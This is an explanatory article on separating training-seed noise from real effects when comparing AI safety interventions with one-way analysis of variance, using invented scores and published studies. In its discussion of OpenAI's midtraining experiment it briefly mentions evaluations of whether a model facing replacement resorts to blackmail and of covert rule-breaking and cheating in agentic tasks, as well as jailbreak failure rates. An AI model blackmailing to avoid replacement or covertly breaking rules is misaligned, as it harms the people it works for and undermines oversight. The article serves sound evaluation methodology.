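# Separating training-seed noise from real effects when comparing AI safety interventions with one-way analysis of variance

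## Why one trained model per intervention is not enough

A safety intervention is a change to a language model's training data or training method that is meant to make the model safer. For instance, developers may filter dangerous material out of the training text or add examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. They test whether the change works by running a safety benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for grading the responses. The result is usually one number, such as the percentage of harmful requests the model complies with.

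That number means little by itself, so researchers train one model with the intervention and another, the baseline, without it, keep everything else the same, and test both on the benchmark. A training run is one complete execution of a training recipe and produces one model. An arm is all the runs that received the same intervention, or all the baseline runs. In published work, an arm often contains a single run.

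The training seed, a number the researcher picks, determines the random numbers used in training. Training with the same recipe but a different seed produces a different model with a different benchmark score, even when the intervention is the same. This variation between runs is called seed noise, and researchers can't tell how large it is from a comparison with only one run per arm.

### Three models from OpenAI

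OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests whether midtraining a language model on stories about well-behaved AI systems makes the model behave well itself. Midtraining is an extra stage of training on selected text. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and before post-training, in which it learns to follow instructions and reason through problems. The paper compares three arms, with one training run each.

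The idea and the documents both came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and had them choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in invented scenarios. On the questions closest to the documents, the baseline model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Mixing in about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems doing the right thing lowered that to 9%, while the same proportion of documents about AI systems doing the wrong thing raised it to 51%.

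OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. It trained one on 230,000 of the aligned documents, another on as many misaligned documents, and the third on neither. It then gave all three the same post-training on mathematics, code and question answering, with no safety training that could have obscured differences between them. The three models were about equally capable afterward.

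On multiple-choice questions closely related to the midtraining documents, the three models ranked as expected. The model trained on aligned documents did best, the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, and the one trained on neither fell in between. The gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and smaller still on questions from an AI safety textbook, which are a little less closely related to the documents.

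The other results showed no consistent pattern. The models with aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five of seven chat evaluations. The model with aligned documents did better on a test of whether a model facing replacement will resort to blackmail, while the model with misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of hard trade-offs about human well-being. Both matched or beat the model without such documents on every chat evaluation, which is odd if the documents' content is what matters. In the agentic evaluations, which test for cheating and covert rule-breaking in tasks, the model with aligned documents scored highest on two tests and lowest on a third. The three models' average scores on the agentic evaluations did not differ significantly.

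OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and the findings "early negative results", and suggests that the effect of the documents fades as the tests become less similar to them. That may well be right, but with only one trained model per intervention, the ranking of the three models can also change because of random differences between training runs.

### Where chance gets into a score

Randomness during training changes the model itself, while randomness during evaluation changes only its score.

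| Source of chance | What it changes | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The model | More training runs |
| Order of the training data | The model | More training runs |
| Hardware arithmetic during training | The model | More training runs |
| Hardware arithmetic while the model answers | The measurement | Repeated measurement |
| Sampled responses | The measurement | More responses per prompt |
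| Automated judge | The measurement | Repeated grading, for the chance part |

The training seed controls a network's random starting weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the shuffled order of the training data. When a run starts from a finished pretrained model, as in OpenAI's experiment, the starting weights are fixed, but the data order is still random. Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness because the model learns from attempts that it samples at random.

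Setting a seed does not control variation caused by hardware. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run these models, add long lists of numbers in whatever order is fast, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that two generations of GPU may well use different orders.

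In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier a hundred times for each source of chance, varying only the initial weights, only the data order or only the low-level arithmetic. The final accuracies spread by about the same amount in each case. Changing only the last digit of a single starting weight, by the smallest step the computer can represent, produced roughly the same spread.

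A small image classifier is very different from a language model. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found pretrained networks orders of magnitude more stable against small disturbances than freshly initialised ones, so the seed may matter less when an intervention starts from a pretrained model. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning with the same data and settings but a different seed gave different harmfulness scores.

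Reusing the seed does not reproduce the same model either. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model twice more from its original seed, with identical starting weights and data order. They gave every model the same safety training and recorded how often each one failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request. Models that shared a pretraining run had nearly the same failure rates across prompts, with a correlation of 0.985. The correlation was 0.814 between models from different pretraining seeds and only slightly higher, at 0.844, between models from separate runs of the same seed. Even the two reruns, which used the same kind of machine, correlated at only 0.851 with each other. "Seed noise" therefore has to include all the variation between runs of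 one recipe, including variation that no seed controls.

The remaining sources of noise do not change the model itself. A language model normally picks each next word at random, with likelier words picked more often, and the temperature setting controls how often it strays from the likeliest word. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, across sampling seeds and temperatures, a model refused on some tries and complied on others for 18 to 28% of prompts. At temperature zero, where the model should always pick the likeliest word, the average rate of such flips fell to 7.8%. Hardware rounding is one likely reason that some flips remained.

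Another language model usually grades the responses, since there are often thousands of them. The same judge can give different verdicts on the same response. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge on one conversation benchmark gave the same verdict three times running in only 61.3% of cases. Scores also depend on which judge is used. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 responses, and the share counted as successful attacks ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, compared with 4 to 5% under human labels. Because this difference between judges is fixed rather than random, using one judge for every arm removes most of it from a comparison, unless the judge misgrades one arm's style of answering more than another's.

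### What the gap between two models contains

It helps to write the score of a single model in arm A as a sum:

$$Y_A = \mu_A + r_A + m_A$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the average score the recipe would give over endlessly many runs, $r_A$ is the distance by which this particular run landed above or below that average, and $m_A$ is the error in measuring this particular model. The gap between one model from arm A and one from arm B is then

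$$Y_A - Y_B = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (r_A - r_B) + (m_A - m_B)$$

The effect of the intervention is $\mu_A - \mu_B$, which nobody observes directly. More test questions, more responses per question and repeated grading shrink the measurement errors $m$ but not the run luck $r$, because every extra question goes to the same two models. Suppose run luck has variance $\sigma_r^2$ in each arm, measurement error on $n$ questions has variance $\sigma_m^2/n$, and all these errors are independent. The variance of the gap is then $2\sigma_r^2 + 2\sigma_m^2/n$. Using ten times as many questions cuts the measurement term to a tenth but leaves $2\sigma_r^2$ unchanged. We also can't estimate $\sigma_r^2$ from one run per arm, because that requires at least two runs of the same arm.

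Better measurement still helps an evaluator detect smaller differences between two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise due to sampling different answers to a question from the noise due to which questions were drawn. Averaging several answers per question reduces the answer noise, and comparing two models question by question usually reduces the question noise. Using both methods makes much smaller differences detectable, but it doesn't show whether two new training runs of the same recipes would differ in the same way.

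In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. When accuracy failed to improve, they blamed the training data and built five more corpora. With 1,000 test questions, their scores had an error bar of 3.4 points either way, but that accounts only for the choice of questions. They point out that judging recipe B worse than recipe A from one score each assumes that training A twice would give the same score twice. When they later retrained one recipe, changing only the seed, the score moved by 7.7 points, more than any of the differences they had been trying to explain.

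OpenAI's results therefore look less certain, including those that came out in the predicted order. If the documents had no effect, three independent runs would still land in that order one time in six, because three models can be ranked in six ways. Luck is a less likely explanation where the results agree with those of Tice and colleagues, but the chat and agentic results have no such support. When a model comes first on two agentic tests and last on a third, the intervention may help with some behaviours and harm others, or the tests may have picked up different chance features of one run. Chance can also hide a real benefit as easily as it can create an apparent one, so the lack of a significant difference between single runs is weak evidence that the documents do nothing. All three versions started from the same pretrained model, so random variation in pretraining doesn't contribute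 to the differences between them.

Training only one model per intervention is a bigger problem when the gap between results is small. Tice and colleagues found a fall from 45% to 9%, and seed noise would have to be enormous to produce a 36-point difference. It could much more easily explain their rise from 45% to 51%. The error bars on both results show variation across eight prompt formats, so they don't show how much a second training run would have differed. Chang and colleagues likewise note that when each pretraining data recipe has only one model, a difference of a few points can come from the models rather than the data.

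Limited compute can be a good reason to train only one model per intervention. Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, and they say they lacked the resources to train with several seeds. They also cite work that found training fairly stable across seeds. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues worked with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They list using one seed per condition in most places as a limitation, and they also attribute it to limited resources. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats seed noise as requiring too much compute to estimate at large scale and proposes using the fluctuation among the last checkpoints of a single run instead.

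Expense is a weaker reason to train only one model per intervention when the experiments are cheaper. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of research ideas about models that become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, estimates that one fine-tuning run of GPT-4o costs about $32. It recommends training at least a couple of models for every setup, because the strength of the effect varies between seeds. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied an intervention closely related to OpenAI's on models of up to 32 billion parameters. They used four seeds per arm in their main comparisons and calculated error bars across those seeds.

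If an arm has four runs, their scores can differ only because of seed noise and measurement, since all four use the same intervention. A researcher needs to know when such repeated runs justify crediting a difference between arms to the intervention, and how the answer changes when the budget allows five runs in one arm and two in another. Ronald Fisher developed analysis of variance for questions of this kind in the 1920s, and applied it early on to crop yields from plots with different varieties and fertilisers. It splits the total variation in the scores into variation between arms and variation within them, both measured as sums of squared distances, so that a researcher can judge whether the arms differ more than they would from seed noise alone.

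## Splitting the variation between and within interventions

One-way analysis of variance starts from a model of where each score comes from. Write $y_{ij}$ for the score of run $j$ in arm $i$:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. The arm effect $\alpha_i$ is arm $i$'s long-run average score minus the overall mean. The run error $\varepsilon_{ij}$ combines run luck with measurement error, which don't need to be separated here because both make models from one recipe score differently. The method is "one-way" because the arms differ only in the intervention.

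The overall mean needs a convention because raising $\mu$ by a point and lowering every $\alpha_i$ by a point would describe the same scores. *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (van Elst, 2013) requires the arm effects, weighted by each arm's number of runs $n_i$, to add up to zero. This makes $\mu$ the average over all runs, so it lies closer to the averages of arms with many runs. *A One-Way ANOVA Tutorial* (Ostwald, 2025) explains that statistical software often replaces $\mu$ with the baseline's average and expresses every other arm as a difference from the baseline. The choice affects what $\mu$ and $\alpha_i$ mean, but it doesn't change the results below.

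### Why the total splits into two parts

Nobody can observe $\mu$ or $\alpha_i$, but the data provide estimates of them. Let $\bar y$ be the grand mean, the average of all $N$ scores, and let $\bar y_i$ be the mean of arm $i$. The distance of any score from the grand mean is then a sum of two distances:

$$y_{ij} - \bar y = (\bar y_i - \bar y) + (y_{ij} - \bar y_i)$$

Simply adding these distances over all runs would give zero, because the positive and negative ones cancel. Squaring them first avoids that, and produces three terms:

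$$\sum_i \sum_j (y_{ij} - \bar y)^2 = \sum_i n_i(\bar y_i - \bar y)^2 + \sum_i \sum_j (y_{ij} - \bar y_i)^2 + 2\sum_i \sum_j (\bar y_i - \bar y)(y_{ij} - \bar y_i)$$

The left side is the total sum of squares. The right side consists of the between-group sum of squares (SSB), the within-group sum of squares (SSW) and a cross term. SSB contains the weight $n_i$ because all $n_i$ runs in an arm have the same arm mean, so the squared distance between that mean and the grand mean is added once per run.

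The cross term is always zero. Chen (2024), in *Theoretical Proofs Related To ANOVA*, shows this by noting that $\bar y_i - \bar y$ is the same number for every run in an arm and can move in front of the inner sum:

$$2\sum_i (\bar y_i - \bar y)\sum_j (y_{ij} - \bar y_i) = 2\sum_i (\bar y_i - \bar y)(n_i \bar y_i - n_i \bar y_i) = 0$$

An arm's scores lie as far above their own mean, in total, as below it. The cancellation happens inside each arm separately, so it doesn't matter that one arm has five runs and another has two. What remains is

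$$SS_{\text{total}} = SSB + SSW$$

This split is plain arithmetic and holds for any numbers sorted into any groups. We need probability only to ask how large SSB would be if the interventions had no effect.

### Ten invented training runs

Suppose a developer trains ten models: five with the baseline recipe, three with filtered training data and two with extra refusal training. The developer then measures each model's harmful-compliance rate, which is the percentage of harmful requests it complies with. A lower rate is safer. All the scores are invented.

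| Arm | Scores (%) | Runs | Arm mean | Distance from grand mean | Part of SSB | Part of SSW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30, 34, 32, 28, 31 | 5 | 31 | +2.2 | 24.20 | 20 |
| Data filtering | 27, 25, 29 | 3 | 27 | −1.8 | 9.72 | 8 |
| Extra refusal training | 24, 28 | 2 | 26 | −2.8 | 15.68 | 8 |
| All runs | | 10 | 28.8 | | 49.60 | 36 |

The ten scores add up to 288, so the grand mean is 28.8. (The average of the three arm means is 28, because it weights the arms equally even though half of the runs are baseline runs.) The baseline mean is 2.2 points above the grand mean, so the baseline contributes $5 \times 2.2^2 = 24.2$ to SSB. The other two means are below the grand mean. Data filtering contributes $3 \times 1.8^2 = 9.72$ and extra refusal training contributes $2 \times 2.8^2 = 15.68$, so SSB is 49.6.

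To calculate SSW, we square each score's distance from its own arm's mean and add the squares. The baseline scores lie −1, 3, 1, −3 and 0 points from their mean, which contributes 20. The filtering scores lie 0, −2 and 2 points from theirs, and the refusal-training scores lie −2 and 2 points from theirs, so each of those arms contributes 8 and SSW is 36. Adding SSW to the between-intervention sum of squares gives 85.6, the same total as squaring and adding the ten scores' distances from the overall mean of 28.8.

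The sums 49.6 and 36 cannot be compared directly because they come from different numbers of independent deviations, called degrees of freedom. The three arm means have two independent distances from the grand mean, since the weighted distances must add up to zero and any two determine the third. For the same reason, the five baseline scores have four independent distances from their own mean, the three filtering scores have two, and the two refusal-training scores have one, for a total of seven. In general, there are $k - 1$ degrees of freedom between $k$ arms and $N - k$ within them, where $N$ is the total number of scores.

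Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives the mean square between interventions (MSB) and the mean square within interventions (MSW). The F ratio is MSB divided by MSW.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between arms | 49.6 | 2 | 24.8 | 4.82 |
| Within arms | 36.0 | 7 | 5.14 | |
| Total | 85.6 | 9 | | |

MSW estimates the variance of the run error. Its square root, about 2.3 percentage points, is the typical distance between a run and its recipe's long-run average. The baseline supplies four of the seven degrees of freedom behind this estimate. The refusal-training arm supplies only one, so it would give a very poor estimate on its own.

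The lowest baseline score is 28 and the highest filtering score is 29, so a developer who trained only those two models would conclude that filtering made the model slightly less safe.

### Why F is near 1 when nothing works

To interpret an F ratio of 4.82, we need to know what F would be if the interventions had no effect. We assume for now that the run errors are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$.

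The squared distances of an arm's runs from that arm's mean add up to $(n_i - 1)\sigma^2$ on average, so the within-group sum of squares, SSW, averages $(N-k)\sigma^2$. Dividing SSW by $N-k$ gives MSW, which averages $\sigma^2$. This is true whether or not the interventions work, because an intervention shifts all the runs in its arm by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged.

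For the between-group part, substitute the model into the arm means. With the weighted arm effects adding up to zero, the distance of an arm mean from the grand mean is

$$\bar y_i - \bar y = \alpha_i + (\bar\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon)$$

where $\bar\varepsilon_i$ is the average run error in arm $i$ and $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average over all runs. Even if every $\alpha_i$ is zero, the arm means differ, because the run errors don't average out exactly. The average of $n_i$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2/n_i$. Multiplying by $n_i$, as SSB does, brings this back to $\sigma^2$, apart from a small reduction because the arm's own runs also pull on the grand mean. Arm $i$ therefore contributes $\sigma^2(1 - n_i/N)$ on average. In the example that is $0.5\sigma^2$ for the baseline, $0.7\sigma^2$ for data filtering and $0.8\sigma^2$ for refusal training. These add up to $2\sigma^2$,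 and dividing by the two degrees of freedom leaves $\sigma^2$.

Real arm effects come on top of this noise. The expected mean squares, which Cotter, in *ANOVA One Way*, gives in a form that allows for unequal numbers of runs, are

$$E(MSW) = \sigma^2 \qquad\qquad E(MSB) = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sum_i n_i \alpha_i^2}{k-1}$$

If the interventions have no effect, the last term is zero, MSB and MSW estimate the same variance, and their ratio should be near 1. If they have an effect, MSB is larger on average. For example, if the three recipes had long-run averages of 31, 27 and 26 and $\sigma^2$ were 5, MSB would average $5 + 49.6/2 = 29.8$, about six times the average of MSW.

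"Near 1" is a loose description in an experiment this small. If the run errors are also normal and there is no effect, F averages $(N-k)/(N-k-2)$, which is 1.4 with seven degrees of freedom within arms. The average exceeds 1 because MSW is sometimes very small by chance, which makes F very large. Even so, F would be below 0.8 more than half the time.

Ostwald's tutorial shows both situations with two example data sets. Each gives the amount of collagen produced by 40 cells, ten under each of four treatments. The within-group mean squares are similar, at 3.85 and 4.20. In the data set where the treatments differ clearly, the between-group mean square is 100.3 and F is 26.1. In the other, the between-group mean square is 2.06 and F is 0.49, so the treatment means are closer together than expected from the spread of the individual cells.

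### What the p-value means

We need the whole distribution of F to say how unusual a value of 4.82 would be if there were no effect, and deriving that distribution requires three assumptions about the run errors.

- They are independent, so that learning that one run came out high says nothing about any other run. Two runs that start from the same unusual checkpoint may violate this.
- They have the same variance in every arm. An intervention that made training less stable would violate this, and the damage depends on which arms have few runs.
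- They follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

If the errors are independent and normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of their squares divided by $\sigma^2$ has a chi-squared distribution. Chen shows that SSW divided by $\sigma^2$ has this distribution with $N-k$ degrees of freedom whether or not the arms differ, while SSB divided by $\sigma^2$ has it with $k-1$ degrees of freedom only when they don't. The unknown $\sigma^2$ cancels when the between-arm mean square is divided by the within-arm one, and if the arms don't differ, this ratio has an F distribution with $k-1$ and $N-k$ degrees of freedom. The textbook chapter *Analysis of Variance and Comparison of Multiple Groups* points out that the test needs equal variances because $\sigma^2$ would not cancel if it differed between arms.

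Unequal group sizes are harmless as long as the assumptions hold. The same chapter reports 1,000 simulated experiments with groups of 10, 20 and 30 normally distributed observations and no difference between the groups. The F ratios closely followed the theoretical curve.

The p-value is the area under that curve to the right of the observed F. It normally takes software to compute, but with exactly three arms there is a short formula:

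$$p = \left(\frac{SSW}{SS_{\text{total}}}\right)^{(N-3)/2} = \left(\frac{36}{85.6}\right)^{3.5} \approx 0.048$$

Suppose all three recipes had the same long-run average and the three assumptions held. If the developer repeated the whole experiment many times, each time with five, three and two new runs, about 4.8% of the repetitions would give an F ratio of 4.82 or more.

The p-value of 0.048 is the probability of getting an F ratio at least this large by chance if the interventions do nothing. It is not the probability that the interventions do nothing, so it doesn't follow that they work with a probability of 95.2%. As Ostwald notes, large F ratios are improbable when there is no effect, but they still happen. To calculate the probability that an intervention works, one would also need to know how plausible that was beforehand and how often a working intervention would produce an F this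 large.

The p-value also doesn't show the direction of an effect. F uses squared differences, so an intervention that made the model much more compliant with harmful requests would raise F just as one that made it much safer would. A small p-value is evidence against all the arms being equal, but finding which arm differs takes separate comparisons between pairs of arms.

The invented experiment has a $p$ of 0.048, just under the usual significance threshold of 0.05, which here corresponds to an F of 4.74. Had the second refusal-training model scored 29% instead of 28%, F would have been 3.84 and $p$ about 0.075. A change of one percentage point in one of ten runs would have made the result non-significant, though the evidence would have been nearly the same. It would therefore be a mistake to base the choice between releasing a model and abandoning the intervention on which side of 0.05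 $p$ falls.

Ten runs are also far too few to check the assumptions properly. Van Elst recommends a formal test of normality for groups of at least 50, and only a look at how skewed and heavy-tailed the data are for smaller groups. Two runs in an arm are too few even for that. Support for the assumptions has to come from knowing how the runs were made, or from larger collections of runs with similar recipes.

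### How much of the variation the interventions explain

A p-value mixes the size of an effect with the number of runs, since even a tiny effect gives a small p-value if there are enough runs. Researchers therefore often add the share of the variation that lies between the arms, called eta squared:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{SSB}{SS_{\text{total}}} = \frac{49.6}{85.6} \approx 0.58$$

The interventions explain 58% of the variation in these ten safety scores, but that figure is too high as an estimate of what they do in general. As *Demystifying Omega Squared* (Kroes and Finley, 2023) explains, the arm means would have differed somewhat by luck alone, and eta squared counts those differences as part of the effect.

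The size of the error is easy to work out when there is no effect at all. Soch (2025), in *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*, proves a result for regression models that covers this case. If the errors are normal and the arms don't differ, eta squared follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, and its average is

$$E(\eta^2) = \frac{k-1}{N-1}$$

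With three arms and ten runs in total, interventions that have no effect would still "explain" an average of $2/9$, or about 22%, of the variation. In one experiment out of ten, they would explain at least 48%. The average rises to 40% with only two runs per arm and falls to 3% with 20 runs per arm.

The extreme case is an experiment with one run per arm, like OpenAI's comparison of three midtrained models. Each arm's mean is its only score, so SSW is zero and eta squared is exactly 1, because the design can't measure variation within an arm. MSW would be zero divided by zero, so the F ratio is undefined.

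Statisticians have known about this bias for a long time. According to Kroes and Finley's history, Truman Kelley proposed a correction, epsilon squared, in 1935, and William Hays introduced the one they recommend, omega squared, in a 1963 textbook. Omega squared follows directly from the expected mean squares. Noise alone contributes $(k-1)\sigma^2$ to SSB on average, so subtracting $(k-1)MSW$ leaves an estimate of the part due to the arms:

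$$49.6 - 2 \times 5.14 = 39.3$$

The run errors of ten runs have a combined variance of $10\sigma^2$, which we estimate by $10 \times 5.14 = 51.4$. The share due to the arms is therefore $39.3/(39.3 + 51.4)$, or 0.43. Rearranging the terms gives the usual formula:

$$\hat\omega^2 = \frac{SSB - (k-1)\,MSW}{SS_{\text{total}} + MSW} = \frac{(k-1)(F-1)}{(k-1)(F-1)+N} \approx 0.43$$

The version with F shows that the correction makes omega squared zero when the F ratio is 1, which is roughly what chance produces.

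Epsilon squared subtracts the same amount from SSB but divides by the total sum of squares alone, which gives 0.46 here. The choice between epsilon squared and omega squared matters little, and much less than using either one instead of eta squared. *Is Omega Squared Less Biased?* (Okada, 2013) found, in simulations with a million repetitions per condition, that epsilon squared was the least biased of the three measures, while omega squared had the smallest typical error.

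Omega squared is negative whenever F is below 1, even though a share of variance can't be negative. Many researchers report zero instead. Okada (2016), in *Negative estimate of variance-accounted-for effect size*, simulated experiments with four groups of five, which would be a generous number of training runs for a safety study. When the true share was 1%, 55% of the estimates were negative. Replacing them with zero raised the average estimate to 5.7%, almost six times the true value. A negative estimate should therefore be reported unchanged in the results table, especially if someone may later pool it with estimates from other experiments. In the text, the sensible interpretation is that the experiment found no sign of an effect.

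The estimate of 0.43 is still imprecise after the bias correction. The standard 95% confidence interval for the true share starts at zero in this example because the p-value is above 0.025. The drop in percentage points, from 31% to 27% or 26%, measures how much safer a model became. The share doesn't, because it also depends on the spread between runs. If a noisier training method doubled that spread, the same drops would make up a much smaller share of the variation, although the average user would be just as much safer. The share helps in judging how far to trust a ranking of single runs, but a decision about whether an intervention is worth its cost should use the difference in percentage points.

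### Variant, seed and checkpoint in an interpretability benchmark

Published AI safety research seldom breaks down variation in this way. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) is one example that does. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that researchers train to break down a language model's internal activity into separate features, hoping that each feature will match a recognisable concept. They aren't safety interventions, but researchers compare them in the same way, by changing something in the training recipe, training again, and seeing whether the benchmark score goes up.

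Chanin trained four variants of one kind of autoencoder on the activity of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. The variants differed in a single setting. Each was trained with three seeds, for twelve runs in all, and Chanin scored each run at nine checkpoints, saved copies from different points in training. That gave 108 scores on each of 34 metrics. For every metric, Chanin then calculated three variances:

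- the variance between the four variants' mean scores
- the variance between the three seeds of a variant, after averaging over checkpoints, and then averaged over variants
- the variance between the checkpoints of a run, averaged over runs

Dividing each by the sum of all three gives the variant, seed and checkpoint shares. Like eta squared, the variant share can't be negative, so chance alone always pushes it above zero. To see how far, Chanin simulated the same design 5,000 times with pure noise. The variant share exceeded 0.05 in about 21% of the simulations, 0.10 in about 2%, and 0.20 in under 0.1%. Chanin therefore treated a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that the variants differ and a share between 0.10 and 0.20 as weak evidence.

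Only seven of the 34 metrics passed 0.20, and four of those measure basic properties such as how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity. Twelve metrics fell in the weak band and fifteen below it. On nine metrics, a different variant came first in each of the three seeds. Chanin treats this as an illustration and not as further evidence, because it would happen 38% of the time if the winners were picked at random.

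The published shares also allow an ordinary one-way analysis, which Chanin does not report. Averaging each run over its nine checkpoints gives one score per run, with the four variants as arms of three runs each. MSB is then three times the variance between variants, and MSW is the variance between seeds. F is therefore three times the variant share divided by the seed share, with 3 and 8 degrees of freedom. It must exceed 4.07 for $p$ to be below 0.05. The F ratios below are approximate because the published shares have only two decimals.

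| Metric | Variant share | Seed share | Checkpoint share | F from run averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | over 200 |
| Classifying text with one feature (sae-probes) | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 10 |
| Changing one attribute without others (RAVEL disentangle) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 2.9 |
| Removing a false association with 20 features (SCR) | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
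| Damaging one classifier but not others with 500 features (TPP) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | about 15 |

The two approaches agree that the variants differ on reconstruction error and the one-feature classifier, but they disagree on the other metrics. RAVEL disentangle passes Chanin's threshold of 0.20, but its F ratio falls short of 4.07. The SCR metric falls in the weak-evidence band, although its variants differ less than expected from seed noise alone. The TPP metric has a variant share of only 0.05, which Chanin classes as no detectable signal, yet its F ratio is large and the same variant ranks first in all three seeds. Its score changes so much during training that the checkpoint share is far larger than the other shares. The score also gets worse as training continues, so a repeatable difference on this metric doesn't prove that an autoencoder is better. Chanin warns that real change during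 training inflates the checkpoint share and that individual shares are imprecise with three seeds.

The disagreement comes mostly from the simulation behind the thresholds, which gave each of the 108 scores independent noise. The nine checkpoints of a run come from the same seed, so they share that seed's noise. If all the noise came from seeds and none from checkpoints, four identical variants would have a variant share of roughly a quarter, above the 0.20 that Chanin treats as reliable evidence.

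## Which repeated runs count as replicates

Before using analysis of variance, a researcher has to know which repeated measurements are independent, because some, like Chanin's checkpoints, are not. A replicate is an independent repetition of the thing a claim is about, and it must be the unit to which the researcher applied the intervention.

If a developer adds refusal examples to the post-training data, each post-training run is one replicate, however many responses the developer collects. The examples go into a whole run or not at all, and every response from the finished model depends on how that run turned out. If the developer filters the pretraining text instead, the replicate is the pretraining run. A safety instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) involves no training. The developer can add it to some conversations with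 a finished model and leave it out of others, so for a claim about that model, each conversation is a replicate.

### Pretraining runs, post-training runs and responses

Every response comes from one post-training run, and every post-training run starts from one pretraining run, an arrangement statisticians call nested. For each of 25 pretraining data recipes, Chang and colleagues did three pretraining runs, post-trained each resulting model twice, and sampled 20 responses to each jailbreak prompt from every post-trained model.

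Each data recipe therefore has six models and more than 385,000 responses to jailbreak prompts, but only three replicates for a claim about the recipe. This is because the recipe determines the pretraining data, and there were three pretraining runs per recipe. The two models made from each run are too alike to count as separate replicates.

| What the researcher repeats | What stays fixed | What the repetition supports a claim about |
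|---|---|---|
| Responses | The model and the prompts | This model on these prompts |
| Prompts | The model | This model on prompts of this kind |
| Post-training | The pretrained checkpoint | A post-training intervention on this checkpoint |
| Pretraining and post-training | The training recipes | An intervention on models made with these recipes |
| The experiment with other base models | The intervention | The intervention on base models of these kinds |

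Repeating a higher level also repeats everything below it, since a new pretraining run needs new post-training and gives new responses. An experiment on pretraining data is therefore sound, if small, with three pretraining runs and one post-training run for each, but not with a hundred post-training runs from a single pretraining run.

### 4,400 responses from ten models

Pseudoreplication means counting repeated measurements of one model as if they were separate training runs. In the invented example, suppose each of the ten models answered the same 440 prompts once, giving 4,400 responses. A researcher who ignored which run each response came from would calculate a p-value by comparing harmful compliance rates of 31% in 2,200 baseline responses, 27% in 1,320 data-filtering responses and 26% in 880 refusal-training responses.

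The usual test for this is the chi-squared test, which compares the differences between the arms with the variation that independent responses would produce. With $m$ prompts per run, $n_i$ runs in arm $i$, arm proportions $\bar p_i$ and an overall proportion $\bar p$ of 0.288, it gives

$$\chi^2 = \frac{m\sum_i n_i(\bar p_i - \bar p)^2}{\bar p(1-\bar p)} = \frac{440 \times 0.00496}{0.288 \times 0.712} \approx 10.6$$

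The sum in the numerator is the earlier between-group sum of squares, 49.6, converted from percentage points to proportions. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.005, compared with 0.048 in the analysis by runs.

The chi-squared formula also contains the number of prompts. If the developer used 4,400 prompts per run and the ten rates stayed the same, chi-squared would be about 106 and the p-value about $10^{-23}$, even though the developer had trained no new models. The F ratio would still be 4.82 and its p-value 0.048.

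Ten runs are too few to show that differences between runs can be ignored, even though those differences look small here. With 440 prompts, independent responses alone would give each run's score a variance of 4.7 squared percentage points, and the variance measured within arms, MSW, is 5.1. But with seven degrees of freedom, the 95% confidence interval for the true variance goes from 2.2 to 21. The F test allows for that uncertainty, while the chi-squared test treats the variance as known, which accounts for most of the gap between the two p-values.

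With 4,400 prompts, the objection fails outright. Response noise would then contribute a variance of only 0.47, and the measured 5.1 would be eleven times as large. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that lies between groups of related measurements, helps to explain how this can happen. A single response, scored as compliance or refusal, has a variance of about 2,050 squared percentage points. Only about 4.7 of that would lie between runs of the same arm, so the ICC would be 0.0023. Treating the responses as independent understates the variance of a run's score by a factor of

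$$1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC} = 1 + 4{,}399 \times 0.0023 \approx 11$$

An ICC of less than a quarter of one percent would thus make 44,000 responses worth about 4,000 independent ones.

The same problem arises among test questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) warns that questions about the same passage are not independent, and recommends clustering standard errors by passage. On popular benchmarks, the clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as those that treat every question as independent. In a comparison of interventions, responses are grouped by training run in the same way that these questions are grouped by passage.

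*No Safe Dose* (2026) tested data filtering on image generators and repeated the training. It compared five models trained on data with 1.21% unsafe images and five trained on data with none. Each model generated images with five generation seeds, giving 25 measurements of the unsafe-image rate per arm. The published 95% intervals are 21.5 to 22.1% without filtering and 16.7 to 18.8% with it.

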